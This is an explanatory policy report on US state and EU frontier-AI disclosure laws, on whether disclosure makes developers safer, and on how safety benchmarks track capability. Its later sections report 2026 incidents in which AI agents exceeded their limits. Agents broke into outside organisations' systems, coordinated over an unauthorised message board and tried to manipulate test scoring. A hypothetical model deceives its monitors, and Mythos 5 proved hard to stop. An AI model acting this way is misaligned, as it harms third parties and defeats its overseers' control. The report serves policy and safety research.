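Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a law covers a particular model, because many developers don't disclose how much computing power they use. New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large developers that have registered. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and consider whether outsiders can check who is covered.

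President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) names the New York and California laws as possible prime targets.

### What the public documents must contain

In all three states, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risk. The laws define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. The definition excludes bias, lost jobs and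 a chatbot's effect on one vulnerable user.

The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment, protection of unreleased model weights and risks from the developer's own use of its models. California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" these subjects, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it handles them. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

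The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. The report gives the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under the framework. A system card that includes all this meets the requirement. Illinois requires the summaries in a machine-readable format, which would make it easier to compare companies.

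This list omits most of the details a reader needs to judge a dangerous-capability test. A developer could comply without giving the number of questions, the human baseline or the margin of error. New York's new AI office can consider requiring developers to publish more.

The European rules require far more detail, but in documents that the public may never see. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, a company must define measurable levels of risk, justify why it considers a given level acceptable and allow a safety margin for weaknesses in its tests. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached. The company must send this framework to the EU's AI Office, unredacted, within five business days of confirming it, and a report on the model before release.

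According to the Future of Life Institute, companies have to publish summaries of these documents only when publication is needed to reduce risk. They don't have to do so for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed. Mistral, for which the AI Safety Index found no published framework, may therefore have sent one to the AI Office without publishing it.

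In Europe, Article 53 of the AI Act always requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Most developers voluntarily disclose very little about this.

### Incidents the public may not hear about

The American definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a frontier model's weights, or loss of control of a model, counts only if it leads to death or injury. Deception by a model counts without any injury, but only if the model uses it to get around its developer's controls, it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and it materially increases catastrophic risk. If a model's weights were stolen and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to file an incident report for the theft alone in any of the three states, but would probably have to tell the EU within five days, because this looks like a serious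 cybersecurity breach.

California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, calls this a marked departure from California's deadline. All three states also require developers to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life or physical safety is in imminent danger.

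These reports are exempt from public-records requests. Lawmakers will instead get annual reports with anonymised totals, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. If only one or two incidents occur in a year, lawmakers will learn little from the total about what happened, and the agency may have to leave out details that would identify the company.

### Trade secrets and the Illinois audit

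A developer decides for itself what to redact from the documents it publishes under the state laws. It must describe each redaction and give the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. But neither California nor New York appoints anyone to routinely compare the published version with the full one.

Illinois requires an annual audit, which has no equivalent in the other two states, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the public documents, but can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, though neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend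 on the result.

The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency agency and attorney general also get a redacted copy, so the auditor may be the only outsider who sees everything.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from transparency to verification. The auditor verifies compliance, but does not have to repeat any tests or decide whether the company's thresholds are sensible. Two developers could both pass by following their own frameworks, even if one treats a model as dangerous when it doubles a novice's chance of making a pathogen and the other only when it can guide a novice through every step.

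### One release under all four laws

Imagine a company with $10 billion in annual revenue that releases a model on 1 March 2028. It used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train the model, has signed the EU Code and sells in all four places. All four laws will apply in full by then, if none has changed.

| Date in 2028 | What happens | What regulators receive | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Staff start using the model | Risk summaries in all three states, on the usual quarterly schedule | Nothing about the model |
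| By 16 February | The company confirms its updated framework for the EU | An unredacted copy within five business days, then a model report before release | Possibly a summary |
| 1 March | Release | Nothing further | A system card, the state-law framework and a summary of training content |
| From March | Outside evaluators test the released model | Nothing automatically | Any findings the evaluators publish |
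| 10 April | The company discovers that the model has deceived its monitors, materially increasing catastrophic risk | Reports in New York and Illinois by 13 April, and in California by 25 April | Nothing at first; anonymised totals around January 2029 |
| 1 October | The company receives its Illinois audit | A redacted report by 31 October | A summary and the redacted report by 31 October |

A reader of the system card would learn that the company had tested whether the model could help with weapons, what it concluded, and whether outsiders took part. If the company had redacted the description of one test for public safety, the reader would see that reason. The reader would not learn about the deception in April unless the company announced it or someone leaked it. The company might have to notify the EU as well, depending on the harm that followed.

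Outside evaluators could be the best source of new information. The Code requires signatories to give enough evaluators free access to the released model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. If evaluators follow the Code's rules, the company can't retaliate against them for publishing, and in most cases can't delay publication for more than 30 business days.

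If the company had released the same model in December 2026, an American reader would have seen the same kind of framework and system card, because California already requires them. New York adds shorter deadlines for reporting incidents and a register of developers, which matter more to officials than to readers. The Illinois audit is the biggest addition for the public.

California could fine a company with $10 billion in revenue up to $1 million, which is 0.01% of that revenue, if it failed to publish its framework. The EU could fine it up to $300 million.

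### No duty to publish research

The mandatory documents are all frameworks, reports on particular models, incident notices, audit reports, or technical and business records. California's legislature noted that companies research the effects of their technology internally and that access to information would help public trust, but it did not require companies to publish that research. The EU Code encourages companies to improve safety methods and share evaluation techniques, but it does not require them to publish papers either.

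The laws therefore would not have ended Google DeepMind's six-month embargo or settled the dispute over OpenAI's economic research. They also allow a developer to keep a new method for detecting deception private, even if every other developer could use it.

Withholding a sound study could still create a legal problem for a developer that publicly calls its model's catastrophic risk low when the study suggests otherwise. A state could argue that the statement is materially misleading. The developer could defend itself by showing that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It could also avoid the problem by saying less publicly about the risk.

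### Early effects

Several developers published new frameworks close to legal milestones, according to the version dates in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Framework | Legal milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | OpenAI, version 2 | |
| 14 May | Anthropic, version 2.2 | |
| 10 July | | Final EU Code published |
| 14 July | Meta, version 1.1 | |
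| 2 August | | EU duties begin |
| 20 August | xAI | |
| 22 September | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | |
| 29 September | | California's governor signs SB 53 |

The timing suggests the laws partly influenced Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind, but companies also revise frameworks when they have new models. xAI's framework is dated the same day as its late model card for Grok 4, so public criticism may also have influenced xAI. Revisions don't always make a framework stricter. Anthropic and Meta both dropped commitments in the first half of 2026, after California's law took effect.

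In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. California can fine a large developer for breaking the framework it publishes under the law, so the developer has a reason to include only commitments it is sure it can keep and to put its more ambitious aims in another document. The separation may help Anthropic change its methods quickly, but it probably also means that California can't enforce every promise in the voluntary policy.

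No fines under the Californian or European rules are publicly known. The absence of fines is only weak evidence that developers are complying, because California's law is less than a year old and the European Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months.

### Voluntary reporting to governments

Companies can also report under the G7's Hiroshima process, as three of the nine developers in the July 2026 AI Safety Index had done. Their published answers let readers compare policies across countries, but companies face no penalty for not taking part.

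The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, so a company that failed to follow it would not be breaking the law. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An audit would help the public only if the company published the findings.

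### Do legal minimums help?

The case for a legal minimum is that the most careful developers already publish most of what the states require, so the law mainly affects the others. California's legislature gave this reason, finding that reporting across the industry was not consistent or sufficient. A large developer that released a model above the California threshold weeks before publishing the model's card, as xAI did with Grok 4, would now risk a fine.

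This argument is convincing about whether documents exist and when they appear. It is weaker for some of the companies that disclose the least, such as DeepSeek and Mistral. The state laws will make them publish more only if they are large enough, their models cross the computing threshold and the states can enforce the law against them. The EU can demand safety information from companies that sell there, but the AI Office may not make it public.

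Critics of minimum standards worry that companies will fill in a form, and METR has already written much of one. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), based mainly on the EU Code, offers model language and blank sections that any developer can copy. METR does not present it as an ideal framework or guarantee that it meets the Code. A developer with no framework could use the draft to learn which decisions it has to make, or could copy the general language and commit to very little. Readers would have trouble telling which it had done until the company had to act on the document.

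The legal minimum could also become the norm if lawyers advise companies to remove anything the law doesn't require. They might do so because a state can accuse a large developer of breaking any specific promise in its framework. Leading developers' system cards don't show this effect so far. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2, for example, goes well beyond the short summaries that California requires.

The frameworks are more exposed to this pressure than the cards, because the penalty for breaking them depends on what the company promised. The Illinois audit could increase the pressure, since a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one. The act calls for recommendations when auditors find that a company has departed from the requirements, but not when it has followed a framework that requires very little.

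## Are developers that disclose more also safer?

In the AI Safety Index, developers with better grades for Information Sharing mostly also have better grades for Current Harms. But this pattern comes mainly from the top three companies, and it doesn't show that disclosure made any of them safer. No published study appears to have measured whether disclosure makes AI developers safer. The other evidence comes from individual cases, including a series of break-ins by AI agents in 2026, and from research on other industries.

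### What "safer" could mean

Researchers could compare developers on four kinds of outcome, and each leaves something out.

| Outcome | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Safety benchmarks | How a model responds to a fixed set of risky or ethical questions and tasks | Behaviour outside the test, and faults in products built on the model |
| Resistance to attack | How often people who try to get around the safeguards succeed | Harm without an attacker, such as a chatbot that encourages self-harm |
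| Recorded incidents | Known failures in testing or use | Failures that nobody noticed or reported |
| Harm to people | Deaths, injuries and losses | Disasters that haven't happened yet, and harms that are hard to trace to a model |

A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several frontier models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings on the AILuminate benchmark under ordinary use. When testers tried to get around the safeguards, every model did worse.

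Harm to people matters most but is the hardest to compare across developers. A company with hundreds of millions of users will probably face more lawsuits than a small one with an equally safe product, and a lawsuit is only an allegation until a court decides it. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its Current Harms domain, which relies on benchmarks and documented incidents, probably understates actual harm.

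### Comparing two grades from the Safety Index

This table ranks the nine companies by their July 2026 grades in both domains. Companies with the same grade each get the average of the places they occupy.

| Company | Information Sharing | Rank | Current Harms | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | 1 | B- | 1 |
| OpenAI | B- | 2.5 | C | 2.5 |
| Google DeepMind | B- | 2.5 | C | 2.5 |
| Meta | D+ | 4 | D- | 6.5 |
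| Z.ai | D | 6 | C- | 4.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | 6 | C- | 4.5 |
| xAI | D | 6 | F | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek | D- | 8.5 | D- | 6.5 |
| Mistral | D- | 8.5 | F | 8.5 |

To get the rank correlation, subtract the average rank (5) from each rank, multiply each company's two results together and add up the products. Then divide by the square root of the two columns' sums of squares:

47 ÷ √(57 × 58) = 0.82

Since 0 would mean no relationship, 0.82 is high. But the top three companies hold the same places in both columns. Ranking only the other six against each other gives

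5 ÷ √(15 × 16) = 0.32

A correlation of 0.32 among six companies could easily arise by chance. Of the possible arrangements of the six Current Harms grades, 27% would give a correlation at least that high. A single company can also change the result. Without Mistral, the correlation is exactly zero. With all six companies, it would have been −0.03 if Meta's Current Harms grade had been an F instead of a D-.

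The two grades are not independent either. They come from the same small panel, and a reviewer who graded both domains may have let their impression of one affect their grade for the other. Disclosure also counted directly towards the outcome grade. Under Current Harms, reviewers credited Alibaba Cloud for its "transparent disclosure of misalignment propensity" (its models' tendency to misbehave).

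The problem of shared graders can be reduced by replacing the Information Sharing grade with Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a different team scored half a year earlier. Across the eight companies that both indexes cover, Transparency Index scores have a correlation of 0.91 with Current Harms grades. Without the top three companies, the correlation is 0.63, and 13% of random arrangements would give one at least as high. These results suggest that shared graders don't explain the whole pattern. However, the two measures aren't fully independent, because the Stanford centre behind the Transparency Index also produces two of the benchmarks used for Current Harms.

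The result also depends on how you measure disclosure. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scores models' documentation, giving 45% of the weight to safety evaluations and critical risks. It puts xAI in the leading group with Anthropic and Microsoft, at about 80%. But xAI came joint last in the Stanford index. Its F for Current Harms came after the reports about sexual images made with Grok. So a company can document a model fairly fully and still release a product that causes serious harm.

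A third factor could produce the correlation even if disclosure has no effect on safety. A rich company can afford both a large safety team and the staff to write long reports. A more capable model may also do better on some safety tests because it understands the questions better. Suppose companies' resources correlate at 0.7 with their disclosure and 0.8 with their safety scores. In a simple linear model where resources are the only link between the two, disclosure and safety scores would have a correlation of 0.56 (0.7 × 0.8).

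### Do safety benchmarks just measure capability?

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how closely safety benchmarks follow general ability. The researchers combined each of 26 chat models' results on 12 ability tests into one capability score, then compared that score with the model's results on safety benchmarks. In this table, a positive number means that more capable models looked safer.

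| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

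Capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so the first three benchmarks measure little that an ordinary capability test does not. More capable models did worse on the last two. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge mostly measure capability, while tests of how a model tends to behave often don't, but the researchers advise checking each benchmark individually.

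"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability improvements as safety improvements. One of its examples is Google DeepMind's use of BBQ Disambiguated, a set of questions about social groups in which the text supplies the answer. Scores on it had a correlation of 0.77 with capability, so a better score could just mean the model is better at reading. A company can do this without lying or hiding anything. It may publish more test results than its competitors and still give readers a false impression of safety progress.

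The Future of Life Institute's reviewers use the term more broadly. They complained that companies were "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly warns that people may take pre-release test results as assurances of safety.

Newer studies find a weaker link between safety and capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models are inclined to act dangerously, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most highly rated models and also among the most inclined to act dangerously, while Claude 4 Sonnet was highly rated and much safer.

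*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) compared ten frontier models in ten languages. Attacks succeeded less often where a model scored higher on general knowledge (correlation −0.47). The correlation shrank to −0.03 after the researchers subtracted each model's and each language's average. The first figure is more relevant for comparing developers, because the adjustment also removes the differences between models.

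A model can also do well on one safety benchmark and badly on another. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four tests of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Llama-3.1-8B did best of 18 models at not completing harmful tasks, but worst at recognising that a harmless record was harmless. It was one of the weakest models on a science test, so it may have left some harmful tasks unfinished because they were too hard for it.

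On one of the benchmarks, a program that answered "unsafe" every time would have beaten five of 21 real models.

Wang and colleagues also show that small samples can mislead. With seven models, they found a correlation of −0.64 between two of the benchmarks, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The Safety Index grades only nine companies, so correlations based on its grades could be misleading too.

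### Why incident counts partly measure candour

An incident reaches a public record only if someone notices it and someone reports it:

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share noticed × share reported

If one company has 20 incidents, notices 90% of them and reports all those it notices, 18 appear on the record. If a second company has 100 incidents, notices 30% and reports a fifth of those, six appear. The second company would look three times safer despite having five times as many incidents.

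Incident counts also depend on how incidents are collected. Stanford HAI reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Human editors review each entry, and coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent cases. The OECD's monitor uses software to collect incidents from news in many languages, and it recorded 435 in January 2026 alone. Neither series shows whether AI became more dangerous, because AI use and news coverage of AI also grew.

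News-based records can also date incidents by when they were publicized instead of when they happened. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated 1 September, the day after Anthropic published a follow-up report, but it describes events between April and July.

Anthropic found those three incidents by searching 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. The incidents occurred in six runs, or about one in 23,500. According to The State of AI, the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. If Anthropic had not looked, or had kept quiet, the public record might have shown no incidents.

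OpenAI also found more cases as it searched. In late September it said it had notified dozens of outside organisations that its agents might have affected, and soon afterwards it raised the number to more than 100. Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that the company was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data. The rising total shows that OpenAI's agents caused more trouble than it first knew about, but not that they caused more than the agents of a competitor that has searched less.

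### The break-ins of 2026

Four developers disclosed in 2026 that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during training or testing. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the date each case became public.

| Developer | Whose systems | When the developer learned | When the public learned | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
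| OpenAI | Hugging Face, an AI platform | 20 July | 21 July | OpenAI announced it; Hugging Face had already reported an intrusion |
| Anthropic | Three organisations | 21–27 July | 30 July | Anthropic announced it after its own review |
| Meta | One company | Late July | 5 August | Meta confirmed a press report |
| Google | Three companies | Late July | 18 September | Google confirmed it after a reporter's enquiry |

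The first date comes from the technical report OpenAI published in August. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how the company found out. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them.

Earlier, on 4 July, OpenAI's agents had caused an outage in one of its internal systems. OpenAI has conceded that it missed warning signs that could have led to an earlier response, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. The company disclosed the attack one day after identifying its own role, but 17 days after the outage.

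*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases all came from tests run by a company called Irregular, whose test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Irregular says it told the developers in late July. OpenAI also had incidents in these tests, separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic was the first of the four to disclose, and Google was the last, seven weeks later.

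The order doesn't match the Safety Index grades well. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had the same grade for Information Sharing, and Meta's was much lower. But Meta confirmed its case six weeks before Google, and both did so only after journalists had asked or published. This is a small test of the grades because it covers only four companies. Reviewers also based the grades on evidence collected before any of these disclosures.

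Governments also had to wait to learn of incidents. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced on 24 September that an OpenAI agent had got into a public health-statistics portal on 18 June, and said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. The government said the agent had not reached any personal information.

### What outside investigators added

OpenAI let three people from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigate the Hugging Face attack at its offices for a total of six days. They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had used an unauthorised message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

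The Decoder had summarised OpenAI's first account as saying that the agents broke in to steal solutions to a test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed more interested in learning how the test was scored. This matters for preventing another attack, because hiding the answers better would help against theft but would do less to stop agents that are trying to manipulate the scoring.

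The investigation was limited because OpenAI chose which week the investigators examined and could remove passages from the report. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR now wants developers to record such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the developer's own investigation.

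Other outsiders found incidents without that kind of access. The research group Transluce reported on 25 September that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Education Department website. Three days later it reported attempts to hack a Canadian government site, but did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported another case on 4 August, from its own tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic published its internal review on 23 October, 11 weeks after the institute made the incident public. The review found that Mythos 5 was hard to stop even after testers told it that it was dealing with real people.

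### How disclosure could improve safety

Outside groups have corrected developers, as METR recently did with its account of the agents' motives and SecureBio did by rerunning OpenAI's virology test. Both corrections improved the understanding of a risk, but neither proves that the models became safer as a result.

Other developers can also act on a disclosure. The clearest case is Anthropic, which says it searched its test runs in response to OpenAI's disclosure. It encouraged other laboratories to do the same. After the search, it notified its testing partner and the affected organisations, temporarily stopped some training and tightened its security. If that partner was Irregular, Anthropic's notice may also have led to the warnings that Meta and Google received in late July, although Irregular has not said what prompted them. Without OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic might have found its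 incidents much later.

It is harder to connect adopting published safety methods to outcomes. Most developers now train chatbots on human feedback, a method that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described in a 2017 paper. The method probably made the models less likely to give harmful answers, but developers would have had a commercial reason to adopt it anyway.

Public pressure is one of the best-supported ways that disclosure can improve safety. A 2018 audit publicly named IBM, Microsoft and Face++ as companies whose face-analysis systems often misclassified the sex of darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini retested the systems in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates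 of 31% and 23% for the same group.

That comparison suggests that being named made a difference but doesn't prove it. The researchers had no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, so nobody knows whether those systems were also improving. The information also came from outside auditors, so the case supports independent testing more directly than voluntary disclosure by developers.

In 2026 OpenAI announced a pause in training the day after it disclosed its agents' activity on US government websites, according to Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety*. Public pressure may have contributed, but OpenAI might have paused because of its findings even if it had not disclosed them.

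Disclosure might also change behaviour inside a company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that publishing how a company uses its own models would help outsiders assess risks and reassure the company's board and safety staff. It also warns that the details could help competitors, attackers or a misaligned model trying to evade safeguards. The paper doesn't measure any of these effects.

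Disclosure could sometimes make people less safe. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026), which concerns sexual abuse images of children, points out that a model card listing safeguards can also show offenders which models lack them. It argues that disclosing safeguards works only if developers can't release a model without them.

### Evidence from restaurants and hospitals

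Researchers have studied disclosure more rigorously in other industries. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared hospital admissions for food-related illness in the county with those in the rest of California, and estimated that the grades reduced admissions by 20%. Inspection scores also rose, and customers responded more to differences in hygiene.

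Restaurant hygiene grading was for years a leading example of successful disclosure. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined it with better data and found that the reported effect on illness did not hold up. A very large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grades began, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. The same apparent effect was also found in nearby counties that had not changed their grading.

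Hospital report cards had worse effects in one study, but another found an improvement in New York, which began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery around 1990. *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (Hannan et al., 1994) found that the death rate, adjusted for how ill patients were, fell 41%, from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992.

In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) asked whether the report cards had caused such improvements. They compared elderly heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania, which published report cards, with similar patients in other states from 1987 to 1994. Surgeons in the two states began operating on healthier patients. Patients found hospitals that suited them better, but costs rose and the sickest patients did worse. Dranove and colleagues concluded that, at least in the short run,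 the report cards had done more harm than good.

This may be partly because surgeons could improve their published scores by avoiding difficult cases. An AI developer could similarly run easier tests, stop research that might find faults, or choose benchmarks on which more capable models score higher. Measuring outcomes directly, as New York did, doesn't remove the incentive to improve scores in these ways.

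The comparison with AI has limits. Inspectors and hospitals used common measures of hygiene and deaths, while AI developers mostly choose and run their own tests. Diners can protect themselves by avoiding a restaurant with a C in its window, but an AI disaster could harm people who never used the product. Food poisoning and surgical deaths are also common enough to count, whereas an AI catastrophe might happen only once.

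### How to measure the effect in AI

A handful of companies is too few for a good study, but researchers could compare individual faults instead. An independent laboratory could test the models of ten developers and find 20 faults in each, such as giving dangerous medical advice. It would exclude any fault that could help attackers and report the others to the developers. It would then publish a random half of each developer's reported faults immediately and keep the rest private for six months.

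After six months, the laboratory would test the models again. If developers had fixed 60% of the published faults and 40% of the private ones, publication would have raised the repair rate by 20 percentage points. Because the published faults were chosen at random, the developer's wealth, capability and general attitude to safety could not explain the gap. About 97 faults in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, so 200 in total would be just enough.

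The laboratory would need to keep its exact test questions secret, or developers could train a model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. It would also have to watch for any developer that fixed private faults because it had seen similar ones published, which would make publication look less effective than it was.

This experiment would measure the effect of outsiders publishing faults. To study disclosure by developers themselves, researchers could recruit 200 small companies that release open models and offer a randomly chosen half free help with writing a full safety report. Checking whether the help led to better reports would be cheap, since Mamirov and colleagues scored the documentation of 50 models for less than $3 in total. Testing each company's next model for safety and resistance to attack would be the main expense.

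Even a clear result from small developers might not apply to OpenAI or Google, which face more public attention and have more to lose. To study the largest developers, researchers could test models from companies that are and aren't covered by the Illinois audits, for several years before and after the audits start in 2028. With so few companies, the study could detect only a very large effect.
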